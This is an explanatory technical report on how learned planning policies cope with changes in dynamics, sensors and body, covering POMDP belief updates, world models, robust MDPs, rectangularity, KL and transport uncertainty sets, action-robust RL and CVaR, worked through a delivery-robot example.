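# Robustness of learned planning policies to changes in dynamics, sensors and body

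## Learned planners and the changes they face

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, and a plan is a sequence of intended actions or subgoals chosen for its predicted outcome. A learned planning policy is acquired from data or practice, and it either plans with a learned model or has learned to plan inside its own neural network. Such policies steer robots, play games and operate software. They depend on regularities in how objects move, what the sensors report and what the agent's body can do. These regularities can fail after training, for example when a floor gets wet, a camera slips on its mount or a motor wears out.

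### The decision process

A robot that carries parcels through an office building might learn its routes in a simulation of the building. Its task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state records where the robot is, how fast it is going and which doors are open, and an action is a command to the wheels. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), are the dynamics. They give the chance of ending up in state s′ after action a in state s. The reward assigns a number to each action in each state, such as a large positive number for a delivery and a small negative one for every second of travel. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there, which is called the Markov property. The robot's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards,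 often with later rewards discounted.

The robot does not get to see the state, however. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an office robot that sometimes stays put after a command to move, and to whose sensors a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Their framework, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), adds a set of observations and the observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of reading o after action a has led to state s′. Since one reading can fit many places, the robot needs a memory. A belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state, holds everything in the past that bears on the present state. The robot revises it after each action and reading:

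b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the dynamics to predict new probabilities from the old ones. The factor in front then gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

Both sets of probabilities enter every update, so an error in either can make the estimate wrong. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in a row of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A command to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise sends the robot west, but the robot stays where it is if the move would take it past the end of the row. It starts with equal odds on the three ordinary cells. If it moves east twice without seeing the goal, it should put a probability of 0.736 on the right-most cell. Suppose a steering fault then cuts the success rate of each move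 to one half. After the same two commands and the same two readings, the correct probability for the right-most cell is 0.167, and the left-most cell is the likeliest, at 0.5. A robot that still assumes the old success rate would put 0.736 on the right-most cell, even though its sensors work perfectly.

### Four kinds of agent

Agents differ in where the looking ahead takes place, and this affects which part of them a change in the world upsets.

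The most explicit form of learned planning is search with a world model, a learned predictor of what the agent's actions will lead to. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and action. When the agent can't observe the true state, the network infers a summary of the history that serves as a belief state. DeepMind's MuZero is a well-known example. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues) describes how it works. An encoder turns past observations into a hidden state, a dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state for any action, and a tree search explores many predicted futures before the program acts. MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and policies, not images.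 Joint-embedding world models also skip the image and predict the next internal representation, while other models generate video frames.

Hamrick and colleagues distinguish decision-time planning, in which an agent searches with its model as it chooses each action, from background planning, in which the model is used to update a policy during training and the finished policy acts without search. The Dreamer series, which Zidan and colleagues describe as learning behavior entirely in imagination, uses background planning. When the world changes, an engineer who corrects a searching agent's model can change its next decision, whereas a policy that learned from the old model's imagined futures generally needs more training before it benefits from the correction.

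A network can also learn to plan without a built-in model. The standard example is DRC, a recurrent network that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that the network plans. Probes detect plans in its internal activity, and intervening on those plans changes what it does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines the same architecture, which can also use extra computing time before it acts. The drawback is that engineers have no separate model to inspect, or to replace when the dynamics change.

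A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a verbal instruction into actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) discusses two examples, RT-2 and OpenVLA. Both start from networks pretrained on images and text, then learn to reproduce the actions in robot demonstrations. This objective does not require the model to predict consequences explicitly, so it takes experiments to find out whether a given VLA plans at all. The boundary between VLAs and world-action models is also blurry, because world-action models learn to predict future images and actions jointly, but some of them skip the image prediction when the robot acts.

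Finally, a language model can control the delivery robot at a higher level. It reads the order and a description of the building and issues steps such as "take the elevator to the third floor", which lower-level skills turn into wheel commands. This planner depends on the dynamics of the skills. As Zhu points out, a model of high-level actions captures the lower-level controller and the machine together. A slippery floor therefore affects the planner by changing how a skill behaves. The skill may take too long, return an error or, worse, return "done" when the robot is still in the hallway.

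### One pass through the planning loop

Model-predictive control (MPC) is the classic way of acting on a model: search for a good action sequence, execute its first part, observe and search again. Suppose the robot has a parcel for an office thirty meters down the hall. It first condenses its recent readings and commands into an estimate z of the present state. It draws up, say, a few hundred candidate sequences of ten wheel commands each, and the world model predicts where each of them leads. A score then ranks the predicted outcomes. In the version that Zhu gives for reaching a goal, with H for the number of steps and z_goal for the representation of the goal, the robot looks for the actions that minimize

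E[ distance(z at step t + H, z_goal) ]

where the expectation runs over the futures that the model generates. The robot executes the first command of the best sequence and discards the other nine. Then it takes a new reading and starts over.

MPC can tolerate some model error because it discards most of each plan and searches again from a new reading. On a newly polished floor, for example, a command that moved the robot 0.5 meters in simulation might move it only 0.4. The next reading shows the shortfall, so the next search starts from the right place, but the model still predicts 0.5. This delays the robot by a few seconds in an open hallway. At the top of a staircase, if the robot needs twice the predicted distance to brake, the correction comes too late. MPC also relies on accurate readings. If the position sensor is off by a meter, every search starts from the wrong place, and searching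 more often does not help.

### Where a change enters

Zhu conditions the transition and observation probabilities on the environment, and suggests a further variable for the embodiment, that is, the agent's body: its shape, mass, joints, motors and sensor placement. In simplified form:

next state ~ P( · | state, action, environment, body)

observation ~ O( · | state, environment, body)

The polished floor changes only P, while a fogged lens changes O. A change of body can change either or both. A weak motor changes P because the same command produces less movement, and a taller parcel rack that lifts the camera changes O because it alters every image. A change of body can also make some states unreachable. If the robot can no longer climb the ramp to the annex, no policy can deliver there, so a failed delivery is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. A new body with a different number of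 motors changes the set of actions, so the old policy's output is no longer a valid command for the robot.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks, sorts perturbations by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. Some alter what the agent observes, some alter the action after the policy chooses it but before it is executed, and some change the environment. Others disturb the reward signal, which matters to an agent that is still learning from it. Changes to the robot's body, such as a torso that grows from 0.3 to 0.5 in length, count as changes to the environment, as do changes in wind and friction.

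A policy sends out commands and gets back readings, and everything between the two is a single system to the policy. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter section, divides an agent into a controller and a body, whose sensors turn stimuli into percepts and whose actuators turn commands into actions. In this account, the controller treats the body and the environment together. Sutton and Barto likewise count a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware as parts of the environment, in a passage from their reinforcement learning textbook reproduced in the forum thread *The definition of self*.

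Changes to sensors and body are hard to tell from changes in the dynamics because they can produce the same readings. For a robot on a level floor with negligible friction, the measured acceleration is proportional to k·g·u/m, where u is the torque command, g the motor strength, m the total mass and k the sensor scale. Halving the motor strength, doubling the mass or halving the sensor scale would each halve the reading. Doubling the command compensates for a weaker motor or a heavier load, within limits, but if the sensor is at fault, it makes the robot accelerate twice as hard as it should. Distinguishing the three requires further evidence. The robot's arrival time at a landmark shows whether it really is late, and a measured push with the motors off shows whether it has become heavier.

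*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point with a delivery robot. The robot's velocity reading depends jointly on its load, the ground friction and the wheel torque, so knowing the load helps the robot work out the friction. A learned world model faces the same ambiguity. According to Zhu, its prediction of the next observation has to average over both the hidden state and the unknown environment. A wrong prediction does not show which of the two caused the error.

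### Kinds of change

A perturbation is a controlled change to dynamics, sensors or body, used to test or train an agent. Nominal conditions, by contrast, are those the agent was trained or tuned for. Four distinctions help to sort perturbations, whether they change the dynamics, the sensors or the body.

The transition probabilities already account for occasional failed moves, so the distribution changes only when the failure rate shifts. Detecting such a shift takes data. If one move in ten fails under nominal conditions, a run of ten moves will still contain three or more failures about 7 percent of the time. What counts as ordinary randomness also depends on the training. Gu and colleagues distinguish tests in which the disturbance is present during both training and testing from tests in which it appears only during testing. Sensor noise that was present in training is part of the nominal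 conditions, so it counts as a perturbation only in the second kind of test.

Changes also differ in how long they last. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on the contextual MDP, a family of decision processes that differ in their context. The context is a setting or set of parameters that stays constant within an episode (one run of the task) but may differ between episodes. The parcels on the robot are a context if each delivery round is an episode. The friction under its wheels changes during the round as it moves from carpet to tile, and Prasanna and colleagues treat it as part of the state in their example. A shove from a passer-by lasts about a second. Learning from a change takes time, so it helps only if the change persists. To handle a shove, the robot needs a policy that can already recover from one.

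A change can be visible to the policy or hidden from it. A robot may have a scale that weighs its load but no sensor that measures friction. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context is always hidden, and the agent has to infer it from its past actions and observations. Some cases fall in between, as when a camera may show the length of a pole that no instrument reports. Simulation can mislead designers about what the policy will be able to observe, because a simulator can provide an exact friction value that won't be available in a real building.

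The remaining distinction is whether the new conditions lie inside the training range. Checking each parameter separately is not enough, as an example in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows. A policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction 0.5 with gravity 1 is therefore within the training conditions. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 combines two values that appeared in training separately but never together, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation in both parameters.

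### Robustness, adaptation and plan reliability

Robustness means that one fixed policy copes with a range of conditions. How well it copes can be measured in different ways; robust decision processes, for instance, evaluate a policy against a whole set of possible dynamics. Adaptation means that the agent adjusts to the conditions during deployment, by updating its weights or using its memory. A robot that always drives slowly enough to stop on a wet floor is robust, but it loses time on every dry day. A robot that tests its brakes at the start of each round and then picks its speed is adaptive. It is faster on average, but it has to complete the test safely before it has measured how well it can stop.

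Policies with memory are hard to classify as fixed or adaptive. Their weights stay fixed, but their behavior can change within an episode as the history builds up, which the survey's definition of zero-shot transfer expressly allows. Such a policy adapts without retraining, and this can't be seen from its success rate alone. The fixed weights are an advantage for certification because, as the survey notes, verification and auditing are likely to be expensive and would probably have to be repeated after each model update.

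Plan reliability is the probability that executing a plan, with any allowed replanning, reaches the goal. It can be low even when nothing has changed, because the route is long and each stretch can go wrong. A small loss under perturbation does not imply high reliability, because a policy that picks its actions at random may do just as badly on a dry floor as on a wet one. A robot with a poor model of the floor may still deliver nearly every parcel if it can undo its mistakes, for example by driving back after missing a turning.

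## Choosing a criterion of robustness

Suppose the delivery robot can reach an office by a short route across the lobby or a longer one along a corridor. On normal floors, the short route succeeds with probability 0.95 and the long one with probability 0.85. On slippery floors, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.82. One building in ten has slippery floors, and the robot has to pick a route before it can determine which kind of floor the building has. Neither route is better on both kinds of floor, so the choice depends on how the designer combines the results for each kind into one score.

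### Five criteria and two routes

A world is one setting of the dynamics, sensors and body. Let J(π, w) be the expected return of policy π in world w. If the return is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure, J is the probability of delivery.

The simplest criterion is the average of J(π, w) over a distribution of worlds. The short route averages 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915 and the long one 0.847. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) points out that domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulated variations, maximizes this average. The average is only as reliable as the distribution. If the simulator makes half of its floors slippery, the averages become 0.775 and 0.835, and the long route scores higher. The two routes have equal averages when about 31 percent of floors are slippery.

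Worst-case return is the lowest J(π, w) in an uncertainty set, the collection of worlds against which the designer judges the policy. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how probable each world is. By this criterion, the short route scores 0.60 and the long one 0.82. However, including a single world where no policy can succeed can make the criterion useless for comparing policies. For example, if the set also includes buildings with a broken elevator, both routes score 0.

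Worst-case regret avoids that problem. Regret is the shortfall from the best result possible in the same world, so it is zero wherever nothing could have succeeded. If the two routes are the only options, the short route has no regret on normal floors and 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22 on slippery ones. The long route has a regret of 0.10 on normal floors and none on slippery ones, so its worst-case regret is smaller. A robot that chooses at random, taking the long route 69 percent of the time, does better still, with an expected regret of about 0.07 in both worlds. The drawback is that regret is hard to compute, because the designer has to know the best achievable result in every world. This report discusses regret again later, in connection with results that infer a world model from an agent's low regret.

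A probability threshold sets a required level of performance and measures the share of worlds in which the policy reaches it. The choice of level can change which route ranks higher. If the required level is 0.80, the short route passes in 90 percent of buildings and the long one in all of them. At 0.90, the short route still passes in 90 percent, but the long one passes in none. The pass rate also doesn't measure how badly the policy does where it fails, so the short route's rate would stay at 90 percent even if the robot never got across a slippery floor.

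Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. If α = 0.2, the worst 20 percent of buildings for either route are the 10 percent with slippery floors and another 10 percent with normal floors. The short route therefore scores (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775 and the long route scores (0.82 + 0.85)/2 = 0.835.

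That calculation ranks worlds by their success rates, but much of the literature applies CVaR to the returns of individual runs. Over all buildings, the short route fails on 8.5 percent of deliveries, so its worst 20 percent consist of those failures plus 11.5 points of successes, with a mean return of 0.575. The long route fails on 15.3 percent, so its worst 20 percent have a mean return of 0.235. CVaR over returns therefore ranks the short route first, although CVaR over worlds ranks the long route first at the same α. When every run either succeeds or fails, CVaR over returns cannot reverse the order given by the average. It can add information beyond the average when returns are graded, for instance when some failures also damage the robot.

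| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over worlds | 0.915 | 0.847 | Short |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.82 | Long |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.10 | Long |
| Share of worlds with success of at least 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Long |
| Share of worlds with success of at least 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Short |
| CVaR over worlds, worst 20% | 0.775 | 0.835 | Long |
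| CVaR over returns, worst 20% | 0.575 | 0.235 | Short |

The criteria disagree most when the policy has to choose without information about the conditions it will face. A robot that could test the floor before choosing a route would avoid most of this disagreement. It would take the short route on normal floors and the long one on slippery floors, with an average of 0.937, a worst case of 0.82 and no regret.

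### The robust Bellman equation

A designer can compare every combination of two routes and two worlds by hand, but needs a systematic method for a policy that makes hundreds of decisions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, begin by observing that the best policy for a Markov decision process may be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, which engineers often estimate inaccurately. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), a report that became a journal article in 2005, develops the theory for the same problem.

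The robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition distribution P(· | s, a) with a set U(s, a) of possible distributions for each state s and action a. This can be pictured as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an opponent called nature then picks distributions from the sets to minimize the agent's expected return. The robust value of a state is the highest expected return the agent can guarantee from that state.

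The derivation works backward from the end of the task. At the final step the agent has no decisions left, so the value of each state is its final reward. One step earlier, the agent takes action a in state s, and nature picks the p in U(s, a) that minimizes the expected result. This result is the reward plus the final value of the next state s′, weighted by p(s′) and summed over all s′. The agent chooses the action whose minimum is highest.

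Further back, nature has two things to choose: the distribution p for the present step and all the distributions for later steps. Suppose that the choice of p places no restriction on the later ones. Nature can then make the remainder of the task as bad as possible from each next state separately. Because the probabilities p(s′) are never negative, lowering each remainder also lowers the whole sum. The minimum over later choices can therefore move inside the expectation, where it becomes the robust value of s′. The agent can likewise choose its best continuation separately in each next state. With a discount factor γ below 1 for later rewards, the result is the robust Bellman equation:

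V(s) = maxₐ min { Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] : p in U(s, a) }

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a known world. Suppose the robot must cross two stretches of floor in a row. On each it can drive fast, with a success probability between 0.60 and 0.95, or slowly, with one between 0.82 and 0.85. Before the second stretch, the robust value is 0.82, the larger of the two worst-case probabilities. Before the first, it is 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. The robot should therefore drive slowly on both stretches, which guarantees at least a 67 percent chance of getting across.

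For tasks with no fixed end, the algorithm starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Iyengar proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution. The agent needs neither memory nor randomness to achieve the robust value.

The extra work is computing the inner minimum, which is easy for many kinds of uncertainty set. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for sets that give each transition a lower and an upper bound. The method assigns every next state its lower bound, then gives the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose the robot ends up in the hallway with probability 0.75 to 0.95, gets stuck with probability 0.04 to 0.20 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.01 to 0.10. The lower bounds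 add up to 0.80, which leaves 0.20. Falling gets 0.09 of this, which brings it to its upper bound, and getting stuck gets the other 0.11. The worst-case distribution is therefore 0.75 for the hallway, 0.15 for getting stuck and 0.10 for falling.

The extra computing time robustness requires depends on the size of the problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that it adds practically no computation, since their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion. In Iyengar's trials on random problems with 500 states, the robust algorithm needed about as many passes as the ordinary one and a little under twice the time. With 2,000 states, it took nearly five times as long as the ordinary one. These increases are modest, but the problems were small enough to list every state, which is impossible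 for a robot with a camera.

### Why rectangular sets can be over-cautious

The derivation depended on the assumption that nature's choice for one state and action does not limit its choices for any other. This property is called rectangularity, because the full uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Iyengar shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value only under this assumption, and warns that the assumption is not always appropriate.

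The rectangularity assumption, that the uncertainty in each transition is independent of the others, fails whenever one physical cause affects several transitions. Suppose a robot carrying a parcel of unknown weight has to climb a ramp and then cross a lobby. A heavy parcel makes the ramp harder but gives the wheels more grip in the lobby, so the success probabilities are 0.80 on the ramp and 0.95 in the lobby. With a light parcel they are 0.95 and 0.80. Either way the robot arrives with probability 0.76. A rectangular set also includes the impossible combination of a heavy parcel on the ramp and a light one in the lobby, which gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. If another route has a known success probability of 0.70, the robust policy takes it, even though the ramp route is more likely to succeed with either parcel.

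Suilen and colleagues distinguish weaker forms of the assumption. An s-rectangular set keeps the states independent of one another but lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The reward the agent can guarantee then depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. In an example from the survey, where one shared probability helps one action and hurts the other, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if nature sees the action first, but 75 if it doesn't. With s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomize, as the best regret policy did for the two routes.

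For convex sets, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the set is rectangular in either sense but is NP-hard in general if it is not, according to results by Wiesemann and colleagues reported in the survey. Without rectangularity, the best policy may also need both memory and randomness. Li and Shapiro (2023) examine how rectangularity links the game, in which nature moves at every step, to a formulation in which the dynamics stay fixed.

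A related question is whether nature can change its choice of dynamics over time. In the dynamic model, it can choose a new distribution every time the robot returns to the same state and takes the same action. In the static model, it has to repeat its first choice. The static model fits a robot whose floors differ between buildings but stay the same during a round. Iyengar proves that any policy without memory has the same robust value in both models when the set is rectangular. A policy with memory can do better against fixed dynamics, because what it learns on the first stretch of floor still holds on the next. A designer who solves the robust Bellman equation gives up this advantage. Zouitine and colleagues call the resulting policies very conservative by design, especially when the set is large.

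When the designer can list a few candidate worlds, a practical alternative is the multi-environment model described by Suilen and colleagues, in which nature picks one complete world at the start and must keep it. Such a model can be rewritten as a partially observable process whose hidden part is the identity of the world. In the ramp example, there would be two worlds, one for each parcel weight, and nature could no longer mix them.

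Disturbances also tend to persist over time. Standard robust training ignores this and may produce a policy that is too cautious, because it allows, for example, a wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, limits the size of each perturbation and also limits the change between successive ones, usually to a fifth of the size limit. The perturbations that remain are a subset of the original ones, so in theory a policy that is optimal against the larger set keeps its guarantee. In the paper's simulations, however, a walking robot trained by an earlier worst-case method tended to topple to one side under the steadier disturbance. Neural-network training finds neither the true worst case nor the optimal response to it, so training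 against a larger set does not guarantee good performance on a subset.

### Sets built on KL divergence and on transport cost

An uncertainty set usually contains every distribution p that is close to an estimated distribution q. The measure of closeness determines which distributions the set includes.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s′) log[ p(s′) / q(s′) ]

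A KL set contains all distributions p with D(p ‖ q) ≤ t, where q is the estimated distribution. Iyengar shows that finding the worst of them reduces to a search over a single positive number λ. The worst distribution is proportional to q(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ), where v(s′) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This reweights the estimate exponentially toward bad outcomes. If q(s′) is zero, the product is zero for every λ. A KL set of any size excludes every outcome to which the estimate gives no probability.

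The transport cost of turning a distribution q into p is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, added up under the plan that makes this total smallest. A transport set contains every distribution whose transport cost from q is within a fixed limit, including ones with outcomes that never appeared in the data.

Suppose the robot stopped within one meter in 90 percent of its tests and within two meters in the rest, and a staircase begins three meters away. Every distribution in a KL set gives reaching the stairs a probability of zero, so the robust policy may drive toward them at full speed. A transport budget of 0.1 meters allows the 10 percent of stops at two meters to move to three meters. This gives reaching the stairs a probability of 0.1, so the robust policy slows down.

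*Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem in a small test where an agent has two actions. The better action in the training model earns 0.5, but the other becomes the robust choice once the perturbation can move more than 0.02 of probability. The calculation depends partly on the value of a state that the training model never reaches. Two robust learning algorithms that explored the training model step by step never visited that state, so they could not estimate its value and still made large errors after 20,000 interactions. A method that could request samples from any state found the robust action. An uncertainty set that includes new outcomes therefore helps only if the designer can estimate their value.

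KL sets have the advantage that their size t follows from the amount of data. They suit cases in which the possible outcomes are known and only their frequencies are uncertain. Transport sets suit changes that shift outcomes by a small physical amount, such as longer braking distances or a slightly tilted camera, but they depend on a suitable measure of distance between outcomes. Physical distance can be misleading, because two positions a centimeter apart can lie on either side of a stair edge. A distance that treats rooms as unordered labels would lose the benefit of transport sets, because it doesn't distinguish nearby rooms from distant ones.

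### Robustness to disturbed actions

Writing down a set of distributions for every state is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead describes the uncertainty by a single number, α, lets an adversary interfere with the agent's actions, and defines two criteria of robustness.

In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the noisy version, the executed action is always a blend, (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. For example, if α = 0.1 and a robot commands 0.5 meters per second forward while the adversary commands 1 meter per second in reverse, the probabilistic version moves the robot forward at 0.5 meters per second with probability 0.9 and backward at 1 meter per second with probability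 0.1, while the noisy version always moves it forward at 0.35 meters per second. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as extra weight.

The probabilistic criterion is a special case of the robust decision process with a rectangular set, and it has a simple Bellman equation. If Q(s, a) is the value of executing action a in state s and continuing under the same rules, then

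V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s, a) + α minₐ Q(s, a)

A robot that plans with this equation avoids places where a single bad command would be disastrous. A deterministic policy is enough here, but the best policy under the noisy criterion may need to be randomized.

The experiments trained one neural network as the agent against another as the adversary in simulated control tasks. The first round used Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, with five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2. Each configuration used five random seeds. After training, the policies ran for 100 episodes without an adversary on bodies whose masses had not occurred in training. The probabilistic version performed best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. The noisy version was often competitive but showed no clear pattern.

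Tessler and colleagues then applied the settings from Hopper to other simulated robots. In most of these tasks, both versions beat the ordinary algorithm, with and without disturbances. The gain without disturbances is surprising because robust training normally reduces performance under nominal conditions. It may partly be due to the adversary improving exploration. The probabilistic version beat the ordinary algorithm on Hopper even with no other source of exploration noise, and it lost its advantage when the adversary did not take part in collecting the data. The noisy version kept most of its gains in that case. On the inverted pendulum, where the task is to balance a pole, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. An adversary this strong may make balancing impossible, or the settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum.

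The single parameter is convenient, but it limits what the criterion covers. The adversary can only produce movements that some command could have produced, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a wet floor that doubles the braking distance even at full brake. The criterion also excludes sensor changes such as a fogged lens, because it assumes that the agent sees the true state.

### CVaR as robustness to model error

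CVaR starts from the spread of results in one model, while robust decision processes start from doubt about the model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove that the two are connected. Let nature multiply the probability of each transition at step t by a factor δₜ, so long as the results are still valid probabilities. Along every complete trajectory, the product of the factors may not exceed a budget η:

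δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

The highest expected total cost possible under this budget is exactly the CVaR of the total cost at level α = 1/η. For returns, where low values are bad, the CVaR is the lowest expected return possible under the budget. Optimizing the average over the worst 20 percent of runs therefore also protects the average over all runs against any model error that makes no trajectory more than five times as likely as it is under the model.

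The two routes show how CVaR over returns differs from CVaR over worlds. With η = 5, the worst case under CVaR over returns raises the short route's failure rate from 0.085 to 0.425, which gives the success rate of 0.575 found above. Part of this increase comes from making slippery floors more common, and part from making failures more common on each kind of floor. Under CVaR over worlds, only the frequency of each kind of floor can change. The share of slippery floors can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives a success rate of 0.775 for the short route and 0.835 for the long one. CVaR over worlds therefore protects against a wrong estimate of how often the floors are slippery, but takes the success rate on each kind of floor as given.

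Chow and colleagues argue that their budget is much less conservative than a rectangular set, because nature has to divide it along the trajectory and cannot choose the worst case at every step. This holds for disasters that require several mishaps. If the robot is lost only after three slips in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, the probability of losing it is 0.001 under the model. A total budget of 5 raises this to 0.005, while a factor of 5 at every step raises it to 0.125. When one mishap is enough, the total budget can be the more conservative choice. Over ten stretches with a 1 percent chance of disaster on each, it allows a failure probability of 0.48, against 0.40 for a factor of 5 per step, because multipliers below 1 on the successful steps allow a multiplier above 5 on a later failure.

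The budget's perturbations affect only events with nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, because multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. KL sets have the same limitation. CVaR and KL sets are also formally linked through entropic value at risk, a risk measure related to CVaR that equals the worst expected return over a KL set of size −log α. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give the definition in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

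CVaR is hard to optimize over many steps. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a study of route planning for planetary rovers, explains that the best policy generally depends on history, because the cost so far affects whether a run will end up among the worst. CVaR is also not time-consistent, so a plan that is optimal at the start may no longer look optimal halfway through. Some planners apply CVaR at every stage instead of to the total cost. This is easier to compute, but it is a different criterion and corresponds to a rectangular set.

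Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm for optimizing the CVaR of the total reward that adds the current risk level to the state. Hau and colleagues found a counterexample in which it returns a suboptimal policy, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. The link between CVaR and model error is unaffected, and the underlying decomposition still gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. The error arises when the algorithm chooses actions, because it lets the agent pick the best action for each way that nature might divide its budget, although the agent actually has to choose first. Godbout and Durand construct a decision process in which no single policy that tracks the risk level this way is optimal for every initial level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Methods that add the accumulated reward to the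 state remain correct, but this extra variable is unbounded.

### Matching the criterion to the deployment

The average suits a fleet that makes thousands of deliveries, where a failure delays a delivery by a few minutes and good records show how often each condition occurs. If the robot can try again, the short route's higher average outweighs its bad days. The average is less suitable if the same people bear the bad days every time. A tenant in a building with slippery floors gets a success rate of 0.60 for years, and other tenants' good results do not make up for it. CVaR over worlds suits this situation, provided the distribution of buildings is roughly known.

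CVaR over returns fits a single operator who faces rare but very expensive runs, such as a company that has to replace a robot after a bad fall. A designer who also wants a good average return can maximize it under a limit on CVaR, which *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* mentions as an alternative.

Worst-case return is suitable when harm is irreversible, physical limits define the set of possible worlds, and no one trusts the probabilities assigned to them, as at the top of a staircase. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of an aircraft controller that must handle a range of masses, shapes and atmospheric conditions, and say that the choice between average and worst case depends on how critical the application is. Worst-case regret is more useful when the worlds differ greatly in difficulty, as when one policy must work in both a modern office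 and an old warehouse.

A threshold is a natural criterion when a contract or regulator sets the required level, such as a success rate of at least 0.80 in 95 percent of buildings. The long route meets this requirement, but the short one does not. The threshold does not limit how often the policy fails in the remaining 5 percent of buildings, so it needs to be combined with a second criterion wherever a failure can injure someone.

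Many systems need more than one robustness criterion. A delivery robot could choose its routes by average return and its speed near stairs by the worst case, because a fall does much more harm than a late parcel.

### Choosing the size of the set

If the uncertainty comes from limited data, statistics can set the size. For a KL set around observed frequencies, Iyengar derives

t = F⁻¹(ω) / 2n

where n is the number of observations of one state and action, ω is the desired confidence, and F⁻¹ is the quantile function of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are next states. Suppose the robot slipped in 10 of 100 trials. At 95 percent confidence t is about 0.019, and the highest slip probability in the set is 0.16. With 100 slips in 1,000 trials, it falls to 0.12.

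The confidence level applies to each state-action pair separately, so in a model with 1,000 pairs, about 50 of the 95 percent confidence sets would miss the true distribution. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) instead use the observation history to construct one region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β. They then look for the policy with the best worst case in that region.

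Iyengar measured the return lost by using such sets on random stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or continue and incur a penalty. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy gave up about 15 percent of the return in the estimated model, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. He suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, which would explain why the loss was small relative to the gain. These were small problems, however, and the worst case was taken over the same sets for which the robust policy was optimal.

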